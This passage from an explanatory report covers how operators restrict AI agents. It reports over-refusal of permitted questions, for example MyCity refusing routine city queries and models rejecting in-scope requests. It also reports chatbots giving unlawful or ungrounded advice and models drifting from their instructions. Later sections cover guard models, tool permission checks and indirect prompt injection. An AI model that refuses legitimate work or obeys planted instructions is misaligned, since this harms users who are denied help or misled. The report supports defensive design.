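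The version with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 73.1 on this test, against 70.1 for GPT-4o mini and 13.1 for LlamaGuard3, a guard model with fixed categories. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged conversations that broke a rule, and recall, the share of rule-breaking conversations that the guard flagged. A score of 73 does not mean that 73% of the verdicts were right, and an operator cannot tell from it whether the guard more often misses violations or flags permitted conversations.

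*AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival model, gives the separate figures from its own run of the same test. DynaGuard judged 80% of conversations correctly. Its precision was 88% but its recall only 69%, so it missed almost a third of the violations. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, had slightly higher precision and a recall of 75%. On the rival's own test, DynaGuard judged only 64% of conversations correctly, when guessing would have got about half right. GPT-5.2's results show that the same model can be too lenient on one set of rules and too strict on another. On the rival's test it caught 94% of violations, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 42% of acceptable conversations.

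A guard may also have learned the typical wording of its training rules without learning to apply new ones. *LPG* (2026) raises this suspicion about DynaGuard and suggests a way to check. The researchers took conversations that broke a rule, deleted every broken rule from the policy and changed the correct verdict to acceptable. A guard that still flags such a conversation is not relying on the current policy. An operator could run the same test on its own scope, for example by deleting the ban on predicting disputes and checking whether the guard then allows such predictions.

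General-purpose models can perform about as well as specialised guards. A separate paper with the same short title, *AdaGuard* (2026), describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that scored 88.2 on a test where the rules varied. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model more than six times as large, scored 88.8. The main advantages of a specialised guard may be its speed and low cost, which matter when it has to read every message. In the *LPG* tests, a 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard took about a quarter of a second per check.

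DynaGuard can also explain which rule a reply broke, so that the agent can try again. When Hoover and colleagues paired it with a small model on a test of following detailed instructions, the share of instructions followed rose from 57% to 64%. Three other guards left that share unchanged or slightly reduced it. Retrying with an explanation suits an adviser, since many bad replies are useful apart from one forbidden sentence.

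#### An off-topic guard at a bank

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested an off-topic guard for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They had plenty of harmless questions from real users but few off-topic ones, so they had a language model write 250. A second model tried to tell the invented questions from real ones and gave its reasons, which the system used to improve the first model's instructions. They then trained a very small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, on the resulting data.

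The published accuracy scores can be misleading, because 154 of the 200 real questions were on topic and a guard that never flagged anything would have been right 77% of the time. The trained guard was right 76% of the time, and the same model without training 77%. Macro F1 calculates F1 separately for on-topic and off-topic questions and averages the two, so ignoring the smaller group lowers the score. On this measure the trained guard scored 0.66 and the untrained model 0.44, the same as a guard that flags nothing. A December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, working from a prompt, scored 0.45.

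Training therefore improved the guard, and the care taken over the invented questions seems to have mattered, because a guard trained on questions from a single unrefined prompt also scored only 0.45. But a macro F1 of 0.66 is modest for a product with a narrow subject, and the test had only 46 off-topic questions. The same method detected prompt injection much better, with a macro F1 of 0.92. A prompt injection often looks unusual in itself, but a guard can tell that a sensible question is off topic only if it has an exact description of what the product covers.

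### How well system prompts held in 2025

Yunis and colleagues used a one-line system prompt, while the 21 agents in OffTopicEval had much more detailed ones. Lei and colleagues tested these agents on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each of three languages (English, Chinese and Hindi), they used 50 in-scope questions per agent and 3,351 out-of-scope ones, in plain and disguised form.

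The comparison covered two open-weight models from each of six families. In English, the refusal rate for plain out-of-scope questions ranged from 25% for the smaller Llama model to 99.9% for Mistral 24B, which was also the only one of the twelve to refuse more than half of the disguised questions. Some closed models did far better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused over 99% of both kinds and still accepted 95% of in-scope questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between them are now more informative than any single figure.

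Results in one language did not carry over to another. Mistral accepted 73% of in-scope questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. Step-by-step reasoning before answering also had no consistent effect across models. It lowered Qwen-3 32B's refusal rate for plain out-of-scope questions from 97% to 38%, but raised the rate for the similarly sized Qwen-3 30B from 82% to over 99%.

The length of the system prompt also affected which questions the models refused. Lei and colleagues divided each prompt into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plain out-of-scope questions with only the first part, 85% with six parts and 71% with all eight. Over the same range, Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 91% to 72%. A detailed scope like the tenancy adviser's is usually worth writing, but each addition can make the agent refuse more in-scope questions,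 which only a test with such questions will reveal.

A reminder placed after the user's message produced some of the largest improvements. In one version, the software added an instruction to disregard the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85% and its overall score by 41 points, and the model still accepted 98% of in-scope questions. In another version, the model first had to restate the user's question in its simplest form. Either reminder raised GPT-5's score by about 3 points.

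The first reminder also made some models reject many more in-scope questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of these questions dropped from 97% to 57%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 74% to 37%. In Hindi, Mistral accepted only 19% after the reminder. A reminder takes almost no effort to try, but an operator that tested it only on forbidden questions would miss these losses.

### Over-refusal and base rates

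The OffTopicEval score, 2AR / (A + R), combines the acceptance rate for in-scope questions, A, with the average refusal rate for plain and disguised out-of-scope ones, R. For Qwen-3 235B in English, A is 99.05 and R is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, which gives

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

For Mistral 24B, A is 73.14 and R is (99.91 + 76.44) / 2 = 88.18, so its score is 79.96. Mistral is the better choice by this measure.

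Suppose an operator has 10,000 conversations in a month, each with one request, and 300 of the requests are plainly out of scope. The base rate, which is the proportion of requests that are out of scope, is then 3%. If the two models behaved as they did in the test, the operator would see roughly these results.

| | Qwen-3 235B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests wrongly refused, out of 9,700 | 92 | 2,605 |
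| Out-of-scope requests answered, out of 300 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of all refusals that were correct | 76% | 10% |

Mistral would stop about two more out-of-scope requests than Qwen, but it would also turn away about 2,500 more people with in-scope requests. The score doesn't reflect this difference in numbers because it weights the two rates equally, although 9,700 people make in-scope requests and only 300 make out-of-scope ones. It also gives disguised questions half the weight in R, although most members of the public have no reason to disguise their questions.

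If b is the base rate, r the share of out-of-scope requests that the system refuses and f the share of in-scope requests that it refuses, then the share of refusals that are correct is

br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When b is small, the result depends mostly on f. Even a perfect r cannot compensate for a high f, as Mistral's last row shows. Staff who reviewed Mistral's refusals would find that nine out of ten were mistakes, and might reasonably stop reading them.

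Disguised requests change the comparison, but perhaps less than expected. If all 300 out-of-scope requests were disguised, Qwen would answer about 214 and Mistral about 71. Mistral would then give 143 fewer improper answers but wrongly refuse 2,513 more in-scope questions. The operator should prefer Mistral only if one improper answer is worse than about 18 wrongful refusals. That could be true if the answer gives a drug dose, but it is hard to believe if the answer is a poem. The real number of wrongful refusals could also be higher, because the in-scope questions in the test were all clear-cut and real users ask vaguer ones.

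Base rates matter just as much for guard models. DynaGuard's results on DynaBench in the *AdaGuard* tests imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of acceptable conversations. With the same error rates, it would correctly flag about 207 of the 300 out-of-scope requests here, but also wrongly flag about 880 proper ones. DynaBench is deliberately difficult, so an operator would probably see fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic, but would need to measure them.

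Many guards produce a score as well as a verdict, which lets the operator choose how many false alarms to accept. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) shows why F1 is a poor guide to that choice. On harmful requests, the Iris guard had an F1 of 88.8 and a DeepSeek model had 88.5. With each model's cut-off set to flag no more than 5% of safe requests, the Iris guard caught 79% of the harmful requests and the DeepSeek model only 47%. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when out-of-scope requests are rare. It would mean up to 485 wrongful refusals among the 9,700 proper requests, which is more than the total number of out-of-scope requests.

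An operator can reduce the harm without a better classifier. When the guard is unsure, the agent can ask what the user meant, or give general information that is certainly within scope. The agent then needs to refuse firmly only when the score is high.

### Long conversations

Most of these tests used a single question, but people who need advice often ask several. A model processes the whole conversation each time it replies, so the system prompt becomes a smaller share of its input as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models moved away from their original instructions as conversations lengthened, in one case within eight rounds. The usual explanation is that models give the instructions less weight as other text accumulates, but researchers have not settled how much of the effect this explains.

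Repeating the instructions can help. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model had to follow fixed constraints while later messages conflicted with them. It exceeded its word limit in the second and third turns, then complied again when a reminder in the fourth turn restated the constraints. GPT-4.1 complied throughout. But distance from the instruction may not be the only cause of drift. *DIAL* (2026) tested a method that acts on every word a model writes, so its influence is never far back in the text. Its effect still weakened over ten turns, though it weakened less in a version whose training included earlier turns of conversation. If operators fine-tune a model on single questions, the limit may therefore weaken in real use.

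Permitted questions can also weaken a topic limit. Lei and colleagues asked their banking agent in-scope questions before an out-of-scope one. As the number of earlier questions grew, most of the five models they tested became less likely to refuse the out-of-scope question, though Qwen-3 30B was an exception.

Answering a single out-of-scope question had a much larger effect. In an agent for human resources, Lei and colleagues chose disguised out-of-scope questions that a model was likely to answer, then followed each with another out-of-scope question. Llama 3.3 70B refused over 99% of plain out-of-scope questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after such a lapse. Its refusals of disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. Mistral still refused 99% of plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. The earlier answer stays in the conversation and may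 serve as an example for the next one. If a guard detects an improper answer, the operator should consider removing it from the model's conversation history as well as hiding it from the user.

A guard that reads only the latest message avoids this influence but loses the context. "What about the second one?" could be on any subject. Pi, Bagavan and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Shoot The Breeze*, describe a model from Amazon that judges whether each new sentence continues the existing conversation. It divides the conversation into overlapping chunks of four sentences and estimates, for each chunk, the probability that the new sentence follows from it. If one chunk matches well, the model relies mainly on that match, because the user may be returning to something from much earlier. If none does, it relies mainly on the average across all chunks. The researchers write this as

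F = (1 + tanh m)m − (tanh m)a

where m is the logarithm of the highest probability and a is the average of the logarithms. When the best match is nearly certain, m is close to 0, and F is close to m. When even the best match is poor, m is strongly negative, tanh m approaches −1 and F approaches a.

They tested this on simulated customer service conversations about video streaming. When a sentence referred to something more than 512 tokens back (a token is a word or part of a word), the model classified 78% of cases correctly, against 64% for a standard method that could not read that far back. As a topic limit, the model is weak because it checks whether a sentence fits the conversation rather than whether its topic is permitted. A tenant's questions can move naturally from deposits to rent arrears, then to debt and then to bankruptcy. The model might accept every step, although the charity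 would want the agent to stop well before bankruptcy. It might also flag an abrupt change from one permitted topic to another. An operator that uses such a check still needs to compare each request with the written scope.

### After a refusal

Even a well-set limit will lead to some refusals, and the wording of a refusal affects what people do next. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared users' reactions to several ways of responding and found that direct refusals consistently drew the most negative reactions. Partial compliance, which gives some of what the user asked for, drew the least negative reactions of the alternatives to a full answer. If someone asks the tenancy adviser whether to withhold rent, it can partially comply by stating the deposit rule and offering the standard letter before it explains that a housing adviser must help with the decision about the rent.

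*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, users either escalated or stopped interacting. It recommends that the chatbot acknowledge the user's position and offer a next step. Many operators use fixed fallback replies, which are easy to check but cause this problem because they are identical every time. An operator could instead approve several replies, so that the software offers an appointment first, for example, and a phone number if the user asks again.

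Users can also decline the help that a chatbot redirects them to. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 recent chatbots in 2,550 conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts kept declining referrals to outside help. Eight chatbots stopped recommending such help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still included a referral after the tenth refusal. Average persistence ranged from almost none for Claude Opus 5.5 to almost complete for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the more capable models were among both the most and the least persistent.

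A person who hears the same phone number ten times may leave, so repeating a referral is not always better. An agent that stops giving referrals may also keep addressing the problem. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 stopped offering crisis lines but still asked about the user's safety. However, an operator cannot assume that an agent that declines to counsel someone will keep referring them to somebody who can. The operator can keep the phone number displayed beside the chat for the whole conversation, whatever the model writes.

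## Restricting the information the agent can use

An agent can give a wrong answer to a question on a permitted topic, as Jake Moffatt found. Many operators try to prevent this by giving the model approved documents and telling it to answer only from them. The British and New York City governments have both tried this with public chatbots. Britain's GOV.UK Chat opened to the public in 2026, the same year New York City shut down its MyCity chatbot, which had advised businesses to break the law.

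### From a collection to an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which operates GOV.UK Chat, has described most of the steps the chatbot takes to answer a question. First, software filters the more than 700,000 pages on the government's website down to about 100,000, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the October 2025 version from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The filter removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with content unsuited to a chatbot. It uses each document's metadata (labels such as its type) and removes whole documents instead of deleting names from them. When a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index, so the chatbot can use a newly published rule without anyone retraining the model.

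The software then splits the pages into chunks, because a page on deposits might cover several subjects and a user's question usually concerns only one. GDS splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings attached, since a chunk that begins "You have 30 days" means little without them. The 100,000 pages produce roughly 700,000 chunks.

The search then picks the chunks closest in meaning to the question, so it can match a question about a boss cutting someone's hours to a page about changes of circumstances. But closeness in meaning does not show whether a page is current or authoritative. The Government Digital Service explains that its staff therefore reviewed every type of document on the site and gave each a weight, which the software combines with closeness when it ranks the results. Ranking is a weaker limit than filtering because a page with a low weight, unlike one the filter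 has removed, can still reach the model if nothing better matches.

The model receives the best chunks in a fixed format, each with its headings and a description of its page. The system prompt tells it to answer only from this guidance and to cite what it uses. The user sees links to the cited pages under the answer.

The last step is to check that the answer is grounded, meaning that the retrieved passages support everything in it. A reviewer or a second model can do this by looking for a passage that supports each statement. GDS scores groundedness in its tests, and an operator could also check every live answer this way, though it would take some extra time. GDS scores factual accuracy separately, which is sensible because a grounded answer can still be wrong. The passage may be out of date, or may apply to somebody in a different situation.

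### What the model learned in training

A closed collection limits what the software shows the model, but the model keeps everything it learned in training. DSIT states that GOV.UK Chat instructs the model to ignore its training data. Software cannot fully enforce this instruction, because the model needs its training to understand the question and the passages.

The chatbot's terms of use, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), state that it only uses information on GOV.UK in its answers. This describes the design fairly, but the design cannot guarantee it. The government's user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns that AI tools can hallucinate, or confidently state false information, and says only that the design minimises the risk.

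Errors in what a model remembers from training are hardest to notice when they are nearly right. If a user asks how much a benefit pays and the retrieved passage explains only who qualifies, the model may supply last year's figure from memory. The link under the answer leads to a government page on the right benefit, so to catch the error the user would have to open the page and notice that the figure is missing.

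### Questions that the documents do not answer

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) studied questions that closely resemble a document but that it does not answer. In *ELOQ*, they call these questions "out-of-scope", but "unanswerable" is clearer here because an operator may well permit the topic.

They generated the questions from 2,000 news articles published between January and September 2024, after most of the tested models' training data ended. A language model listed each article's main claims. The researchers then hid about a third of the claims at a time, had the model guess what was missing, and repeated this over several rounds. They discarded any guess that the article supported and turned the rest into questions. For example, one article reported that an American football player had recovered from an injury. The resulting question was how his catching ability had influenced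 his team's decision to draft him in 2020, which the article never discussed. Human annotators checked 216 questions and found that about 95% had the correct label.

These questions easily mislead a search engine. When Peng and colleagues ran them through five search methods, the article each question was based on ranked first in 46% to 56% of cases and in the top ten in 75% to 85%. A passage that matches a question well is therefore about the right subject, but it may not contain the answer.

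The researchers then gave each model the article and the question, and counted how often its response made clear that the article had no answer. A response that began with "yes" or "no" counted as a failure even if it later stated that the answer was missing. They tried a basic prompt, a prompt with two worked examples, and a prompt that told the model to reason step by step and to say so if the article did not answer the question.

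| Model | Basic prompt | Two examples | Reason, and say if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 62% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 77% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 82% | 92% |

These models are now old, and current ones may do much better, but the effect of the prompt is still instructive. With a basic instruction to answer from the document, which is how many operators would first write it, even the best of these models answered 29% of the unanswerable questions. Peng and colleagues credit the improvement in the last column to step-by-step reasoning. But that prompt was also the only one that explicitly told the model to admit when there was no answer, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The test also did not penalise a model for saying that an answerable question had no answer.

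They also trained probes on three small models, and each probe detected unanswerable questions better than the same model did when asked directly. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as asking a 70-billion-parameter model directly. The small models apparently encoded that the answer was missing, but their replies often didn't reflect it. An operator that runs its own model could use a probe to block unanswerable questions before the model writes anything.

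### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

GOV.UK Chat sends only some messages through retrieval. Its router, a language model, sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. "How do I register a company?" would presumably go to retrieval. "Should I register a company or stay self-employed?" is a request for advice, so the chatbot should offer a way forward without recommending either option.

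Many questions fall between these types. The Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), states that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice", while DSIT promises "quick, personalised answers". The two statements are compatible only if personalising means selecting the guidance that fits someone's situation. In one of the government's sample questions, a new parent asks how the government can help. A useful reply has to take account of the parent's circumstances, and it can easily move from listing the available schemes to recommending one.

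If GOV.UK has only part of the answer, the chatbot gives that part and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. If the question is ambiguous, it can ask what the user meant. GDS added this feature after the first pilot, because some users had received no answer to permitted questions when the chatbot could not confidently answer them as phrased.

One guard blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes its answer. A second guard has another language model check the draft for advice and for problems of tone and quality, so it can catch some of the router's mistakes. In the two public pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate answer, and none succeeded, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Government security testers also found the chatbot resilient but warned that nobody could guarantee that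 every such attempt would fail.

These checks make users wait. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. This would require substantially redesigning some of the guards, presumably because a guard that checks the finished draft cannot block a sentence the user has already seen.

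GDS evaluates the system in three ways:

- **Automated tests** compare the chatbot's answers with ideal answers to the same questions. A language model scores factual precision (how much of what the answer states is correct) and factual recall (how much of what it should state is there), as well as relevance and groundedness. Other tests check whether the router labels questions correctly.
- **Manual evaluation** has subject experts and content designers read conversations and score them. Security specialists also try to make the system fail.
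- **Live monitoring** flags possible problems in real conversations for a person to review.

The automated tests let GDS check each change quickly, but they cover only the questions someone thought to include. Staff find the missing questions by reading the logs.

### The pilots and the launch

In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version of the chatbot 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% on the latest, and the chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. The Government Digital Service attributes the improvement to both its own changes and better models, so it is unclear how much the restrictions on sources contributed.

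If both rates apply to the same questions, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. An incomplete answer can still do harm, for example if it leaves out a deadline.

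The figures on users' opinions are weaker. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 survey responses from the app pilot.

GDS made the chatbot available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. By the official launch, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. GDS said the chatbot performed as well as it had in the recent pilot. If so, and if all the questions were in scope, about 1,300 of the answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete. GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. It also wanted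 to connect users to departments' support staff, because some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York launched its chatbot in October 2023 to help people start and run businesses. It was to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages about regulations, incentives and ways to avoid fines, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). Mayor Eric Adams said at the launch that the internet was full of misinformation, but that the city could limit where the chatbot got its information and so "make sure the information we give you is the accurate and correct information", according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023).

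In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked New York City's chatbot questions that a small business owner might ask. It told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and so is the third except in rare circumstances (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). The Associated Press found more errors a few days later. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the chatbot suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, and recommended telling the customers.

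The published answers do not show which step failed. The search may have missed the right page, the city's pages may not have stated the rule, or the model may have misread a passage or answered from its training. The answer about tips suggests an error in the model's reasoning. Wilkins quotes a version in *Fight City Hall* in which the chatbot set out some information and then wrongly concluded from it that employers could keep part of their workers' tips. Microsoft, whose AI service powered the chatbot, said it was working with the city to make answers accurate and based on official documents.

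The city kept the chatbot running and strengthened the warnings on its page, which now told users to check every answer and not to treat any as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice". A warning on the page does not reach the model unless the operator also puts it in the prompt.

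The city also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it added content from 311, the city's general information service. By that summer, the chatbot was refusing many questions it should have answered. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes how it refused questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance. The chatbot replied that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics", although these questions were about such topics. The city's technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23 of them.

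Small differences in wording could decide whether a user got an answer. The auditors asked about a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful. When they changed the last words to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed reply. They warned that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. The chatbot also refused a question about business waste, then answered it in detail when the auditors asked again in the same words.

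The technology office claimed an accuracy rate above 95%, which is higher than GOV.UK Chat's 90%. But the office didn't base its rate on the number of questions users had asked. When the auditors did, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office's figure also left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement", while GDS counts many incomplete answers as inaccurate. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave it a thumbs down. Annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, so that share probably overstates dissatisfaction among all users.

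In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said scrapping it could save around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### What users may supply

An operator that controls the agent's documents must also decide what information users can add. Users supply information in their questions, uploaded files and earlier messages that the system keeps.

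GOV.UK Chat's terms forbid users to enter personal data. Before the system stores a question or sends it to the model, software checks the question for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards. If the software finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user why. This enforces the limit only for data with a recognisable format, so a name or a diagnosis in an ordinary sentence would normally get through. The guard on the output is then supposed to withhold any answer that contains personal data, but the question stays in the system. DSIT states that questions and answers are stored in encrypted form for 12 months and that authorised members of the GOV.UK AI team can read them.

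Asking users to leave out personal data is unlikely to be enough, because people who need help with their own case expect to have to identify themselves. For example, one reader asked for help with a visa in a public comment under the launch announcement, and included spaces for a passport number and an application number, both now blank.

A stricter filter would also make the answers worse. Guidance rarely depends on someone's phone number, but it often depends on other personal facts, such as their age, income, health or immigration status, and an agent that rejected these could explain only the general rule. An agent that renews prescriptions, as in Utah's pilot, also has to know what the patient takes, and one that mediates a dispute has to receive each party's confidences and keep them from the other. A sensible limit would let the tenancy adviser ask for the date of the deposit and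 the type of tenancy, but not for the tenant's name until she books an appointment.

Uploads can supply facts that no collection contains, such as the date on a decision letter. They also bring in text that the operator has not approved, which may be out of date or contain a prompt injection. An operator can reduce the risk from outdated text by having the agent use uploads only for facts about the user's case and take the rules from the operator's own collection. If a letter from 2023 states an income limit, the agent should take the current limit from the guidance and use the letter only for what the office decided about this claimant.

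Earlier messages are also a source of information. GOV.UK Chat uses them to interpret follow-up questions, but *About GOV.UK Chat* advises users to clear the conversation before changing the subject, because this makes the answers more accurate. If an agent remembers users between conversations, old information can affect its accuracy for longer. A tenant who was a lodger in March may have her own flat by September, so the agent should confirm facts like this before relying on them.

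### How narrow should the collection be?

MyCity was meant to draw on about 2,000 pages and GOV.UK Chat draws on at least 80,000, yet MyCity gave worse advice. The two are hard to compare because New York released its chatbot in 2023, while GDS spent more than two years testing GOV.UK Chat before releasing it widely and used much newer models by the end. But the results contradict the mayor's claim that limiting the sources would make the answers correct.

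A narrower collection prevents some errors. The model cannot copy an outdated rule from a page outside the collection, and it has fewer contradictory passages to reconcile. But the same filter can also remove useful facts. For example, GOV.UK publishes employment tribunal decisions that name the people involved, so a filter against personal data presumably excludes them. A worker who asks whether her dismissal was unfair may then get the general test from the guidance without any examples of how tribunals apply it. That is reasonable for a public information service that does not give advice, but an agent that helps a law centre's caseworkers would need the decisions.

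Including a rule but leaving out its exceptions is more dangerous. Suppose the housing charity's collection includes its guide to deposits but not its guide for lodgers, whose deposits landlords in England generally do not have to protect. A lodger asks whether her landlord is late in protecting her deposit. The agent finds the 30-day rule, calculates the date and tells her he is. The answer is on topic, the passage supports it and the link works, so it would pass a check for groundedness. The charity could prevent this mistake by adding the missing guide and attaching a line about who the rule covers to every chunk on deposits, much as GDS attaches headings.

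Operators can use unanswered questions to decide what to add, but they first need to find out why each one went unanswered. If no document contains the answer, someone has to write or add one. If a document does contain it, the fault lies in the search, the router or the prompt, and adding more documents could make failures more likely by increasing the number of near misses in the search results. MyCity refused questions about rubbish collection and business licences months after the city had added more documents, and asking the same question again sometimes worked. A shortage of documents therefore cannot explain all of its refusals.

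Los Angeles avoided some of these problems with an older design. In 2024 its chief information officer told the Associated Press that the city closely curated the content of its chatbots, which did not use large language models. A chatbot that can only return staff-approved text will not invent a law about tips, but it cannot combine two pages to answer a question that nobody anticipated.

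## Restricting the agent's tools and channels

A chatbot's wrong answer misleads the reader, but an agent with tools can also act on its mistake, for example by closing the wrong claim or sending someone's records to a stranger. Operators limit this risk with least privilege, an old computer security principle under which each program gets only the access its task requires.

### Least privilege for an agent

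The operator starts with a list of permitted tools. According to *CAST* (2026), the simulated airline in τ-bench, a family of tests for customer service agents, has 13 tools, six of which can change records. An airline that wanted its agent only to answer questions about bookings could leave out all six.

A permitted tool may still let the agent do too much, so the operator also limits the tool's arguments, the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool. For example, a refund tool might accept only orders from the past 30 days. Utah's prescription pilot blocks controlled drugs.

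*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also advises operators to give an agent no more access than its user has. It describes a booking assistant whose user asks whether a friend has any bookings that week. If the assistant can read only the user's calendar, it can't reveal the friend's, so the friend's privacy doesn't depend on the model's judgement, as it would if the assistant could read everyone's calendar.

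Permission to read should be separate from permission to write. Blocking write access prevents the agent from changing the record, but not from repeating elsewhere the private data it has read.

Caps limit the damage from repeated mistakes. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling, limits goodwill payments to $200 per case to approximate the authority of front-line staff. To enforce such a limit, the software has to add up all the payments in a case, because an agent limited to $200 per payment could make ten. Rate limits similarly cap the number of calls, and *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes them among the familiar safeguards it adapts for agents.

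The operator can require a person to confirm irreversible actions before the agent takes them. This works only if confirmation requests are rare. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that users who find the requests annoying stop reading them.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

If an operator puts these rules only in the system prompt, the agent is asked to follow them but nothing enforces them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a tool call has a definite structure, with a name and a set of values, even though the reasoning behind it does not. Ordinary software can therefore check the call against a rule and reach the same verdict every time, whatever the model has read.

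A check on an agent's actions is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. If the agent's own program holds the password to the email system, a confused or hijacked agent may be able to send mail unchecked. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a design in which only one component, the executor, can carry out actions. The agent proposes an action, and trusted software adds the identity of the logged-in user. A policy engine then approves or denies that exact request. Before acting, the executor verifies that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not already been used. If the recipient of an email changes after approval, the executor refuses to send it.

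### A benefits adviser's rules

Suppose the benefits office gives its agent a narrower job than before. It may read the caller's own claim and book an appointment, and nothing else. The office could write the rules like this:

```
allow read_claim(claim)
    if user.signed_in
    and claim == user.claim

allow book_appointment(slot, reason)
    if user.signed_in
    and slot in free_slots(user.office)
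    and reason in {"change in income", "appeal", "other"}
    and user.bookings_today == 0
    and user.confirmed(slot, reason)

block every other call
```

Every value that begins with "user" comes from the sign-in system or a button on the screen. The model cannot set these values, so persuading it that the caller is somebody else has no effect.

The woman whose employer cut her hours signs in and asks to see someone on Tuesday. The agent proposes `book_appointment("Tuesday 10:00", "change in income")`. The software finds that she has signed in, the slot is free at her office, the reason is on the list and she has made no other booking today. It shows her the slot and the reason, and she presses "confirm". Every condition now holds, so the software books the appointment for the person who signed in.

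She then asks the agent to check her sister's claim, number 5520. The agent proposes `read_claim("5520")`. The software blocks the call because 5520 doesn't match the claim number on her own account. It returns a message that the agent may read only the caller's claim, and the message is the same whether or not claim 5520 exists. The agent can then explain that her sister has to sign in herself.

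The office could simplify the first rule further by removing the claim number from the tool's inputs, so that the tool always fetches the caller's own record and the agent cannot request another. A request to change the claim fails because no rule allows it. Blocking by default matters because nobody can list every harmful call in advance.

### Prompt injection

These limits also reduce the damage that prompt injection can do. In a prompt injection, the agent mistakes text for an instruction. The user may write that text, or, in an indirect prompt injection, someone else may plant it in a web page, email or document that the agent will read while working for the user.

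If a letter uploaded to the benefits adviser contained such text, the agent might obey it. But its tools would still only let it read the caller's own claim and propose an appointment, which the caller would have to confirm. An agent that could also send email would be much more dangerous.

Operators can try to detect injections before the model reads them. Shi and colleagues tested three detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace messages while reading text that contains planted instructions. All three often missed injections and often flagged harmless text.

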